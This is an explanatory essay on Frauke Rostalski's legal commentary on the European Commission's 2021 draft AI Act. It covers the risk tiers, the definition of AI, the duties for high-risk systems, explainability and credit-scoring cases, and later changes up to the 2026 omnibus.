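# Frauke Rostalski's commentary on the EU AI Act and European AI regulation

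## What did the Commission propose in 2021, and what has Rostalski written about it?

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the original draft, COM(2021) 206, on 21 April 2021. German lawyers call that draft the KI-VO-E, where the E stands for *Entwurf*, "draft".

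Frauke Rostalski was among the German lawyers who commented early on the Commission's 2021 draft. Since August 2018 she has held a chair in criminal law, criminal procedure, legal philosophy and comparative law at the University of Cologne. Her CV (Universität zu Köln, *Lebenslauf*, 2021) lists doctorates in law (2011) and philosophy (2017), and membership of the German Ethics Council since 2020. Erik Weiss co-wrote two of her four main texts on the draft and has also published with her on criminal law.

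### The proposal in outline

An EU regulation directly binds companies, authorities and private persons in every member state, whereas a directive only sets goals that each national parliament must write into its own law. The Commission drafts the text. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, then negotiate over it and must both approve it. The April 2021 text therefore had no legal force, and commentators were responding to a draft that could still change.

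The Commission chose a risk-based approach, with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Rostalski (2022) counts four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, low and minimal. She adds in a footnote that German writers do not all use the same labels.

The draft's bans, set out in Article 5, covered, among other things, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. This technology identifies people at a distance by comparing bodily features, such as the face, with a database.

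High-risk systems would stay legal if they met set requirements. A system counted as high-risk if it was part of a product that EU safety law already covered, such as a medical device, or if it served a purpose listed in Annex III. The annex had eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, policing, migration and the courts. For low-risk systems, Article 52 mostly required transparency, so that people would know when they were talking to a machine or watching a deepfake. All other systems faced no new duties, though the Commission hoped that companies would sign up to voluntary codes of conduct.

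The proposal gave most duties to the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Before a high-risk system went on sale, its provider had to assess it against the requirements, in some cases with an outside testing body, and keep the documentation. Importers and distributors had to make lighter checks. The "user" had to follow the instructions, monitor the system in operation and keep its logs.

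A "user" in the draft is someone who uses the system professionally. If a bank scores loan applicants with software it has bought, the bank is the user, and the applicant has no role in the scheme of duties. The adopted law uses "deployer" instead, which is harder to confuse with "consumer".

The Commission's draft left enforcement mainly to the member states. Each would appoint supervisory authorities, and a European Artificial Intelligence Board would help coordinate them. The draft allowed fines for banned practices of up to 30 million euros or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

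The adopted law gives the Commission a larger role, because its AI Office now supervises general-purpose models such as large language models. For most other systems in Germany, a ministerial draft bill of autumn 2025 named the Federal Network Agency as the central authority. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, discussed that bill at a press briefing of the Science Media Center. He liked the single point of contact for companies but thought part of the plan might breach EU law, because the AI Act assigns oversight in fields such as biometrics and policing to the data protection authorities and the German bill did not.

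### Where the proposal came from

Rostalski traces the draft back to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a panel of advisers to the European Commission. In her view, the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which published a long report in 2019, gave the process substantial support. The European Commission followed the recommendations with a White Paper in February 2020, and the 2021 proposal built on it and made it more specific.

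She covers all this in a few sentences and does not try to show which recommendation ended up in which article. But she knew the first stage well. The Universität zu Köln's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2023), her list of publications, includes a comment on the expert group's ethics guidelines that she wrote with Fruzsina Molnár-Gábor and Timo Rademacher in 2020, a year before there was a draft.

Rostalski also explains why the Commission wanted a law. The Commission argued that tighter regulation would help innovation because rules create trust, and a society that does not trust a technology will not adopt it. *Maßnahmen der EU zur Regulierung von KI* (2025), a paper by the research staff of the Bundestag, the German parliament, likewise presents the EU's work from 2019 to 2024 as regulation meant to build trust.

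In her passage on the draft, Rostalski attributes the argument to the Commission and cites its explanatory memorandum. Some pages later, she makes a similar argument in her own name, writing that mistrust can keep even very useful AI applications out of consumers' lives and that technical standards and certificates can counter that mistrust. She treats the idea that rules or certificates change what people think of AI as a premise, and a plausible one, but gives no evidence for it in either passage.

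Since 2019 Rostalski has also led the legal side of a project to develop a certificate for trustworthy AI applications, with the Fraunhofer institute IAIS and the University of Bonn as partners. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds the project, and her CV puts her own share of an April 2021 grant at 850,000 euros. She therefore has a professional interest in certification, though that doesn't make her wrong about it.

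Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna who was involved in the early stages of the AI Act, said at the Science Media Center briefing that the Commission had also wanted a lean, clear law rather than a second GDPR (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016). She thinks the public now sees the Act as a regulatory monster, a perception she considers unfair and blames largely on poor communication.

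Rostalski also compares Europe with the United States. During Donald Trump's first term, the US government published principles for agencies that write rules on private-sector AI, including public trust, fairness and risk management, and Congress provided for a National AI Initiative Office to steer the work. Rostalski concludes that the Americans were less keen on regulating than the Europeans.

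### The four texts

The first is an article with Weiss, "Der KI-Verordnungsentwurf der Europäischen Kommission" ("The European Commission's draft AI regulation"). It starts on page 329 of the 2021 volume of the *Zeitschrift für Digitalisierung und Recht* (ZfDR), a law journal that Rostalski co-edits. In her later chapter, Rostalski cites it as an overview of the draft and points to pages 331 and 332 for a fuller discussion of what counts as AI. Her list of publications links to several other articles but not to this one.

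The second text, *Verbraucherrechtstage 2021*, is a short expert paper that Rostalski wrote for the annual consumer law conference of the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection. She also designed and moderated the conference, which was held in July 2021 and asked how Germany and Europe can use AI in a trustworthy way. The paper is about nine pages long, has no footnotes, and is available in full on her chair's website. It covers the legal problems that AI creates for consumers: discrimination, opaque decisions, poor training data and weak enforcement. Its examples come from finance, insurance, work, mobility, medicine and the justice system.

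Only one paragraph of this paper discusses the Commission's draft. Most of the rest covers law that was already in force, such as the GDPR and Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, and what future rules should achieve. So when Rostalski calls for something in the paper, she does not necessarily mean that the draft lacks it. Her one real judgement of the draft's quality in that paragraph is that the Commission has clearly defined the duties of providers of high-risk systems.

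The third text is her chapter in the conference volume, pages 251 to 268. The publisher, Mohr Siebeck, released the whole book under a Creative Commons licence, so this text is open too. Rostalski edited it together with the Federal Ministry for the Environment. That looks like an odd partner for a book on AI, but responsibility for consumer protection had moved there from the Ministry of Justice. (The imprint has 2022 as the year of publication; her own list has 2023.)

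The chapter mostly repeats the expert paper, with the same sequence of topics and long stretches of the same wording, but adds footnotes, so the two are not independent statements of her view. The changes tend to make her claims more exact. In the paper, for example, she wrote that AI systems are often black boxes for the people who use them. In the chapter she says this only of systems based on machine learning, which is what the argument supports, since a simple rule-based program can be easy to follow.

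The fourth text, also written with Weiss, deals only with Article 5. It is the third chapter, starting on page 35, of *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit, 2023), a handbook from the legal publisher C.H. Beck. The subtitle, "legal questions and compliance", suggests that the handbook is meant for practising lawyers and companies. Rostalski and Weiss discuss each ban in turn and then make suggestions for the rest of the legislative process. These suggestions come under headings on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and AI in the justice system, but their content is not clear from the headings alone.

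This chapter is the hardest of the four to obtain. The university's repository has only a catalogue entry for Rostalski and Weiss (2023), in *Die verbotenen Praktiken im Bereich der Künstlichen Intelligenz [Art. 5 KI-VO-E]*. The entry is also a little unreliable, since it ends the chapter on page 41, while the handbook's table of contents lists sections of it as late as page 48.

All four texts are about the draft. Rostalski's list of publications stops in September 2023, before Parliament and Council had agreed on a final text, so it cannot show whether she has written about the adopted law. A later version of the handbook covers the AI Act as adopted and again has a chapter on prohibited practices, but that chapter may not be by her and Weiss, so its authorship needs checking before it is attributed to them.

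Three of the four texts came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Wendehorst said at the briefing that the Commission's draft was not properly suited to generative AI and that the legislators then made makeshift repairs. A commentator writing in 2021 could hardly have discussed those repairs.

### From the draft to the law in force

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May (Rohrßen 2024, *KI & CE*). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but Article 113 phased in its application over several years, and the legislators changed that timetable in 2026.

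| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree politically |
| 13 March and 21 May 2024 | Parliament, then the Council, approve the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models start to apply |
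| 27 July 2026 | The digital omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | General starting date of the AI Act, and the old date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans start to apply |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems built into products |

The "digital omnibus on AI" is an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. (In EU jargon, an omnibus changes several existing laws at once.) According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it was signed on 8 July 2026, published on 24 July and took effect three days later. That was less than a week before 2 August, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply.

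The deadline for the high-risk systems in Annex III is now 2 December 2027, and the deadline for those built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026), the federation of European leasing companies. The first deadline was delayed by sixteen months and the second by twelve, from the August 2027 date originally set in Article 113. The high-risk rules that Rostalski wrote about in 2021 are now law, but as of December 2026 their main duties do not yet bind any provider.

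Besides moving dates, the omnibus widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias and gave the AI Office a bigger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The basic design is still that of 2021, and *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the risk-based approach remains. According to AKOS, Article 5 has since 2 December 2026 also covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent.

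## Which systems should the law cover, and how should it rank their risks?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system, and almost everything else in the Act depends on that definition. The bans and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply to a program that falls outside it, however much damage the program can do.

### What counts as AI

The Commission's 2021 draft defined an AI system as software that was built with at least one technique listed in Annex I and could produce content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The list covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, statistics, search and optimisation. The knowledge-based methods included expert systems, which are programs that apply specialists' knowledge of a field.

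Rostalski supports this breadth. In her 2022 chapter she describes AI as technology meant to automate intelligent behaviour such as perceiving, drawing conclusions and deciding. She writes that people who talk about AI often mean machine learning, but that simple systems with rules written by hand by experts are rightly included too. She takes her description of these rule systems from the Data Ethics Commission's 2019 report. Her 2021 expert paper has the same general description of AI but not the sentence on rule systems. She gives no reason for her view in the chapter and refers readers to the ZfDR article for the full discussion.

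Jana Engelhard and Anja Schiemann, who like Rostalski work on criminal law at Cologne, took the opposite view in *Der EU-Kommissionsvorschlag einer Verordnung für künstliche Intelligenz aus rechts- und kriminalpolitischer Perspektive* (2022). They welcomed a definition based on technical properties, since there is no agreed definition of intelligence, but found the Commission's too wide. Annex I covered simple deterministic software, which lacks the features that the Commission gave as its reasons for regulating AI, such as opacity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. They feared that strict rules for conventional software would hold back technical progress.

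Engelhard and Schiemann also discuss an argument that would help Rostalski. Two other German lawyers, Ebert and Spiecker genannt Döhmann, had suggested that it may not matter whether AI or ordinary software carries out a banned practice, because the ban is about the harm. Engelhard and Schiemann reply that the same definition of AI also governs the high-risk rules, which the Commission justified by the special properties of AI.

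This reply has some force against Rostalski in particular, since her chapter limits the black-box problem to machine learning. But her worries about discrimination also apply to rule systems, because an official can write a rule that deducts points from women. That would be a decent reason to include rule systems, although equal treatment law already deals with some of these cases.

### One scoring rule under both texts

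The legislators dropped the list of techniques. The adopted wording, which Ukrow (2025) reproduces in *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)*, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after it goes into operation, and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Inference is the key criterion, since adapting is optional.

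Recital 12, which Zankl reprints in *KI-Verordnung*, explains the word "inference". (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own.) Under the recital, the definition of an AI system should not cover systems that carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people. Inference goes beyond simple data processing and includes deriving a model from data and drawing conclusions from encoded knowledge.

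Suppose a bank's credit officers write a rule for small loans, and a program applies it. An applicant gets two points for a monthly income above 3,000 euros and one point for at least two years in the same job. A missed payment in the past year takes away three points. The program recommends a loan for anyone with two points or more. Someone who earns 3,200 euros and has had the same job for five years, but missed one payment, ends up with zero points and gets no loan.

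Under the 2021 draft, this program was probably an AI system. It is software, people set its goal, it produces a recommendation, and one can call it a very small expert system because it records what the credit officers know. Annex I set no minimum level of complexity, although the bank's lawyers might object that a few lines of arithmetic are not a knowledge-based method. Annex III listed assessing creditworthiness, so the program would have had to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

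Under the adopted Act, the bank's scoring system is almost certainly not AI, because people wrote every rule and the computer only adds up the points. The rejected applicant has to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, which the AI Act leaves untouched. The bank has a reason to prefer a rule that its staff can read and explain.

If the bank instead has a program work out the points from old loan files, that program derives a model from data and probably falls under the Act. A large expert system that combines hundreds of rules to reach a conclusion is harder to classify. The fact that people wrote all its rules suggests that it falls outside the definition, but it also draws conclusions from encoded knowledge, as the definition seems to require. The Commission issued guidelines on the definition in February 2025, but they are not binding, so the courts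 will have to settle such cases. The legislators thus rejected Rostalski's position for the simplest programs, but it may still hold for expert systems.

Besides the definition, exemptions also limit the Act's scope. The draft exempted AI for purely military purposes, which Engelhard and Schiemann found hard to understand given the risks. The legislators kept this exemption and extended it to national security.

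### Criticality as the yardstick

Once a program counts as AI, its treatment depends mainly on what it is for, which Rostalski calls the criticality (*Kritikalität*) of the application. In her account, criticality determines whether the law allows a use, and on what conditions. Software that sorts texts needs no special checks when a company buys it to filter spam, but it becomes a high-risk system if the provider sells it for sorting job applications. The Commission introduced the four levels in 2021. Its White Paper a year earlier had only separated high risk from everything else.

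Rostalski describes this approach more than she defends it, but it is fair to count her as a supporter because she uses it in her own proposals. She suggests that the law should require more explainability for more critical applications, and she considers compulsory official approval appropriate for systems that intrude heavily on people's rights.

Rostalski gives more limited support to the Commission's argument that regulation promotes innovation by creating trust. She does not distance herself from it, but her own version concerns standards and certificates, and she never claims that this draft would increase innovation. The argument also works only if the rules apply to systems that people distrust. If Engelhard and Schiemann are right about conventional software, the wide definition that Rostalski defends would have imposed costs on programs that people did not distrust.

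Rostalski found the providers' duties clearly defined, so she is not a general critic of vague drafting. Engelhard and Schiemann, however, called some of the requirements behind those duties too unspecific. The two judgements are compatible, because a law can specify who has to do something without specifying how much is enough.

### Criticism in the ZfDR article

The ZfDR article that Rostalski wrote with Weiss is more critical, at least as Engelhard and Schiemann report it. Their account consists mostly of footnotes, which often cite several other authors for the same point. It shows which positions Rostalski and Weiss took, but seldom their arguments.

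They called the definition a "dynamic conception" (p. 331) because the Commission could have updated the list in Annex I without a new law. Engelhard and Schiemann thought the phrase apt and liked the flexibility, but they did not think it made up for the lack of a precise definition. The adopted Act no longer has such a list.

Their main reported criticism of the high-risk level is that the areas in Annex III did not cover every high-risk use (p. 347). Engelhard and Schiemann add examples from an article by Martin Ebers, Veronica Hoch and others: insurance, real estate, and health care beyond what product safety law covers. The draft let the Commission add uses to the annex only if they fell within the eight existing areas and were at least as dangerous as the uses already there. Engelhard and Schiemann ask why comparable danger should not be enough to add a new area. They call the restriction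 a rigid *Sektorenbezug* (roughly "tie to sectors"), a noun they credit to Rostalski and Weiss.

Insurance is a good test of this criticism. Rostalski's expert paper lists it among the fields where AI can intrude considerably on consumers' rights, and the chapter describes software that estimates a customer's risk and calculates the premium automatically. The draft's Annex III did not mention insurance. The adopted annex includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car or household insurance, and the Commission still cannot add a ninth area by itself.

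Rostalski and Weiss also pointed out that the levels overlap (p. 350). A chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system because of its purpose, but it must also meet the transparency duty of the low-risk level by telling applicants that they are talking to a machine. The familiar picture of a pyramid, with each system on exactly one level, is therefore misleading. A provider has to check every set of duties separately.

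At the low-risk level, providers did not have to disclose that a chatbot was a machine if this was obvious from the circumstances. Rostalski and Weiss, like Engelhard and Schiemann, saw that it was unclear when this would be the case (p. 351). The adopted law specifies that it must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. That helps a little, though companies will still disagree about what such a person notices.

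The draft treated emotion recognition mostly as a matter of transparency. Rostalski and Weiss thought the requirements needed rethinking (pp. 352 f.), and Engelhard and Schiemann agreed. Their example of misuse is identifying someone's emotional weaknesses and then taking measures to "strengthen" them, which could considerably affect how that person's personality develops. The legislators also tightened the rules. Annex III now lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, and Article 5 bans it in workplaces and schools, with exceptions.

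### Does the Act really weigh risks?

Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, makes the more basic objection that the approach is not properly risk-based, because it does not weigh a system's benefits against its risks and because it sorts systems into categories fixed in advance. A regulator judging each case would consider how likely and how serious the harm from a particular system is, and what people would lose without it. Under the 2021 draft, a credit-scoring system was high-risk because credit scoring was on the list, regardless of whether the system was better or worse than the bank employee it replaced.

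This objection also applies to Rostalski's account. She writes at length about the advantages of AI, from safer traffic to better medical treatment and cheaper access to justice, but leaves them out of her description of criticality. If she had followed Ebers, she would have had to ask whether a large benefit can justify lighter duties for a dangerous system.

Failing to weigh benefits matters most for the bans, since a ban removes the benefits along with the harm. A high-risk system stays legal, and its provider only has to pay for the checks. Fixed categories also have an advantage over case-by-case assessment, in that a small company can look up its product in a list before starting development.

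The legislators took up part of this criticism. Under Article 6 of the adopted Act, a system listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people. The draft's criteria for changing the annex covered only harm and existing protection, but the Commission must now also consider the size and likelihood of a use's benefits. The benefits of an individual provider's system still do not lower that system's risk level.

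### Models without a fixed purpose

The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models, although its definition of AI covered them because Annex I included machine learning. They were hard to rank because the draft classified systems by their intended purpose, and a language model can write poems, summarise medical records or screen job applicants. A company that turned such a model into a hiring tool would have been the provider of a high-risk system, but it might not have known enough about the model's training data to document it.

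The Council tried to fix this before ChatGPT appeared. *Das Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz der Europäischen Union (KI-Verordnung)*, by Ashkar and Schröder, refers to Articles 4a and following of the Council's text of 25 November 2022, under which some requirements for high-risk systems could also apply to general-purpose systems. The final Act instead has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models.

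Stricter duties, including safety evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents, apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The amount of computation is an indirect measure of the model's capabilities and doesn't depend on how people later use it. Rostalski's account, in which the rules depend on how critical the application is, fits the 2021 draft well but leaves out this part of the law.

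The flexibility that Rostalski and Weiss saw in the draft would not have closed the gap either. The Commission could have added techniques to Annex I, which already listed machine learning, or new uses to Annex III, but it had no power to create duties for a model that did not yet have a particular use.

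## Do the duties for high-risk systems protect the people affected?

Under the Commission's 2021 draft, software that assessed loan applicants was a high-risk system, and its provider had to meet the seven requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The Commission wanted these requirements to protect people such as the applicants, but the draft gave applicants no rights of their own. Providers and users owed their duties to the authorities and to each other.

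### The seven requirements

Article 9 required risk management for as long as the system was in use. The provider had to list the known and foreseeable risks, judge how serious they were in normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test the system against criteria chosen in advance. Some risk could remain if the provider judged it acceptable and told the user about it. In credit scoring, one risk is that the system rejects people who would have repaid.

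Article 10 required the provider to look for gaps and possible bias in the training and testing data, which had to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Article 11 required technical documentation before the system went on sale, so that authorities could check it. Article 12 required the system to log its operation automatically.

Article 13 required instructions on the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and output that the user could interpret. Article 14 required that a person be able to oversee the system, which included understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. Article 15 required an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but set no minimum, so it did not limit how many good borrowers a scoring system could wrongly turn down.

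Of the duties for high-risk systems, human oversight deals most directly with individual cases, but Rostalski gives an example of how it can fail. The Austrian employment service uses software that rates unemployed people's job prospects, partly from their age, gender and nationality, and she sees a risk that staff will adopt its suggestions without question. Article 14 addressed this risk by requiring that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. However, staff with a heavy caseload can be aware of this tendency and still approve every recommendation.

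The adopted Act keeps all seven requirements under the same article numbers.

### Who checks the provider?

Before a high-risk system went on sale, it had to pass a conformity assessment. For most of the uses in Annex III, the provider carried out the assessment itself by checking its own quality management and documentation. An outside testing body was involved mainly for remote biometric identification, and only if the provider had not fully applied official technical standards. The provider then signed a declaration, put the CE mark on the system and entered it in an EU database.

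The European Commission planned to make banks' conformity assessments part of existing banking supervision, according to the explanatory memorandum to its *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the German version of the draft AI Act. The legislators dropped this plan, so a bank that develops its own scoring system will now assess it internally, like any other provider in this area.

Rostalski favours compulsory authorisation for highly intrusive systems, a much stricter requirement than self-assessment. She adds that authorities could continue to supervise such systems once they are in use. She states this as a general principle, without saying whether the draft meets it or which systems she means. But the same paper lists financial services among the fields where AI can intrude considerably on consumers' rights, so credit scoring is a plausible candidate. Adopting this idea would have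 changed the Act more than anything else she asks for.

The case for authorisation is that a provider has an interest in passing its own test, and the people affected cannot see its mistakes. But an authority would need enough experts to examine every such system, and to re-examine it whenever the provider changed it substantially.

Rostalski also looks to technical standards and voluntary certificates, again without citing particular articles of the draft. She asks how standard-setting bodies can properly consider consumers' interests. The adopted Act presumes that a system complies with the law if it conforms to the official "harmonised" standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published only one such standard for high-risk systems,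 on quality management. Providers therefore still have no official standard for, say, how representative their data must be.

Rostalski argues that certificates empower consumers by confirming a product's quality. That makes sense for someone buying a voice assistant, but less so for a loan applicant, who does not choose the bank's software and may not know that it exists.

### Explainability instead of transparency

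Rostalski distinguishes transparency from explainability, which people often lump together. She calls a system transparent if someone can follow its workings completely, and explainable if someone can show the main factors behind a particular decision. She thinks transparency is rarely achievable in practice because many models are too complex, but that explainability is technically much easier.

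She therefore argues that the law should require AI systems to be explainable, and more so the more critical the application. A loan refusal needs much more explanation than a film recommendation. She argues this because legal judgements depend on reasons. If nobody knows why a system recommended a refusal, nobody can tell whether the refusal was lawful, and a person who suffers harm may be unable to prove what caused it. She also mentions "transparency by design", which means building systems to be explainable from the start.

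This is the only demand that she links to specific articles of the draft. In a footnote to her 2022 chapter, she notes that Articles 13 and 14 already contain something like it, since they apply only to high-risk systems. But they match her demand only loosely, because Article 13 uses "transparent" in yet another sense. It means clear enough for the user, here the bank, to interpret the output. A bank could learn from the instructions that a system is less accurate for young applicants without learning why it turned down this applicant. The draft also did not require the bank to pass on what it learned.

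### Good data and proof of discrimination

Rostalski writes that the law must first define what makes training data good. In her view, the data must not be skewed against a group, and whoever collects it must respect data protection law. If a hiring system's training data is biased against women, its recommendations will be too.

Rostalski acknowledges that there often isn't enough data of the quality the law calls for. Anonymising data can remove what a system needs to learn. Artificial data helps only if it closely resembles the original, and then the privacy problem returns. She does not resolve the resulting choice between giving up an application and accepting worse data. As a partial solution, she suggests federated learning, in which many separate devices each train a model and send only the trained model to a central point. That may protect privacy, but it doesn't by itself reduce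 bias, because bias in the local data ends up in the combined model.

Her argument about data is general, but it applies directly to Article 10. The draft required data to be "free of errors and complete", a standard most real data sets cannot meet. The adopted version requires this only "to the best extent possible", so the legislators answered her question by accepting imperfect data. Both versions let providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions to find and correct bias, and the 2026 omnibus widened that permission.

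Equal treatment law governs how discrimination is proved. Under section 22 of Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, claimants need only prove facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. Rostalski sees many reasons to give people affected by AI the benefit of this rule. But she expects proof to remain difficult even if they also get a right to information. One reason is that an applicant sees a single refusal, while discrimination by software usually shows up only across many cases. She asks lawmakers to deal with the problem but does not propose a rule.

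The European Commission presented its draft as a complement to discrimination law because the draft required providers to test their systems, check their data and keep records. Those records could contain the evidence that an applicant claiming discrimination lacks. The draft let authorities that protect fundamental rights request the documentation, but it gave applicants no such right.

### A refused loan in 2021

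Rostalski uses the example of a bank that refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. Suppose the applicant is the one from the earlier scoring example, who has a steady job but missed one payment. This time the bank has bought software that learned to score people from old loan files, and a clerk follows its recommendation to refuse the loan.

If the draft had been law, the software company would have had to meet the seven requirements and complete the conformity assessment. The bank would have had to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data, monitor the system and keep the logs. Neither would have had to give the applicant a reason, and the bank would not even have had to mention the software. The draft's duty to disclose AI covered people who deal with a machine directly, such as chatbot users, not people whom a machine scores in the background.

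The applicant would have had to rely on the GDPR, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Rostalski points out that this right can conflict with trade secret protection. In her reading, a company has to disclose the basic logic of its algorithm but not the exact formula. She cites a 28 January 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Schufa, the country's best-known credit agency. The court held that Schufa had to disclose which personal data had gone into a woman's score but could keep the weighting of the factors secret. The ruling supports her reading but doesn't settle it, because it concerned the old German data protection act and the GDPR did not yet apply.

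The people affected faced a further obstacle when an outside agency calculated the score, because the GDPR right depends on a decision based solely on automated processing. The agency could say that the bank had made the decision, and the bank could say that a clerk had made it and that the bank did not know the formula.

Rostalski says trade secrecy could be a considerable obstacle for consumers. She asks whether future AI regulation should strengthen their claims to information, if necessary through procedural instruments.

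### The same applicant in December 2026

The EU's Court of Justice has since used the GDPR to remove much of this obstacle. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a woman had been refused a loan after Schufa passed on her score. Schufa told her the score and outlined how it calculates such scores, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers make the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, which makes the agency that knows the formula accountable for it. Whether a bank relies on the score strongly enough has to be decided case by case.

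The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) of 27 February 2025, concerned a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula is not enough, but it may be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

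The Court also ruled that a company invoking trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Rostalski had this kind of procedural instrument in mind, and the Court's standard is close to her notion of explainability. Both rulings interpret the GDPR as it already stood, so they needed no later starting date.

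The applicant could now learn, for example, that the bank would have approved the loan if not for the missed payment. This helps people check whether they really missed it, but it helps less against discrimination. If the software also marks down applicants from certain postcodes where many immigrants live, an explanation of one case may never reveal this.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 also covers consumer loans, and member states have to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand an explanation and a review by a person, even if the machine did not decide alone.

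The AI Act itself now contains a right to an explanation, which the 2021 draft lacked. Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 26 also requires the bank to tell applicants that it uses such a system. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and recitals 9 and 10, which Zankl reprints, leave existing remedies and data protection rights unchanged.

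The applicant may not be able to use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act already applies, but the article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules on those systems start in December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that it owes no explanation under this article.

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. These rules address Rostalski's worry about proving causation, but only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those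 from a refused loan, or discrimination by itself. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made other claims for damages easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Rostalski also recommended collective actions, since one faulty system usually affects many people. The legislators went beyond the draft and amended the 2020 directive on such actions, which is listed in the Act's full title as Zankl reprints it. The amendment allows consumer associations to sue over breaches of the AI Act. An association can collect hundreds of refusals and look for a pattern, which no single applicant can do, but it cannot sue over the high-risk duties before they apply.

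### Do the duties ask too much of companies?

Many companies say the duties are too heavy. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) examined this complaint in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, written for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, then a workshop with 15 participants. They chose the participants to cover different sectors and sizes of organisation, and sorted the answers into themes.

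The study gives a good picture of the kinds of problems people expect, but it cannot show how common or expensive they are. The German AI Association supported the study and opened its networks to the researchers, which may have influenced who took part. Some answers are also exaggerated. One interviewee said the AI Act was about a thousand pages long, but it takes up 144 in the EU's Official Journal.

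Most participants supported the aims of the Act and the risk-based approach, but the companies complained about unclear categories, late guidance and having to document the same thing twice. N26, an online bank, estimated that the conformity assessment overlaps by about 90 per cent with German supervisory rules on risk management in banks. Small firms feared the costs most, and some companies said they avoid high-risk products altogether. But a recruitment software firm called the requirements feasible and said documentation had always been part of good engineering.

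Two of the findings bear on Rostalski's proposals. An association of small digital companies told Hacker and colleagues that its members do not know how to test for bias without breaching data protection law, which is a practical version of the problem she raises about good data. The head of a medical software firm said the outside bodies that test medical devices are overworked and too few. Compulsory authorisation for AI would need similar expertise and could face the same shortage.

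Vera Lúcia Raposo also considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo calls the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gained the EU more time. The omnibus did simplify documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for the somewhat larger "small mid-caps" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but it left the seven requirements in place.

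The civil society groups had the opposite complaint. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, told Hacker and colleagues that the public will see little of the information companies must produce, and that individual rights to transparency are arguably weaker than under the GDPR. Both complaints can be right, because a company can spend a lot on documents that the people affected never see.

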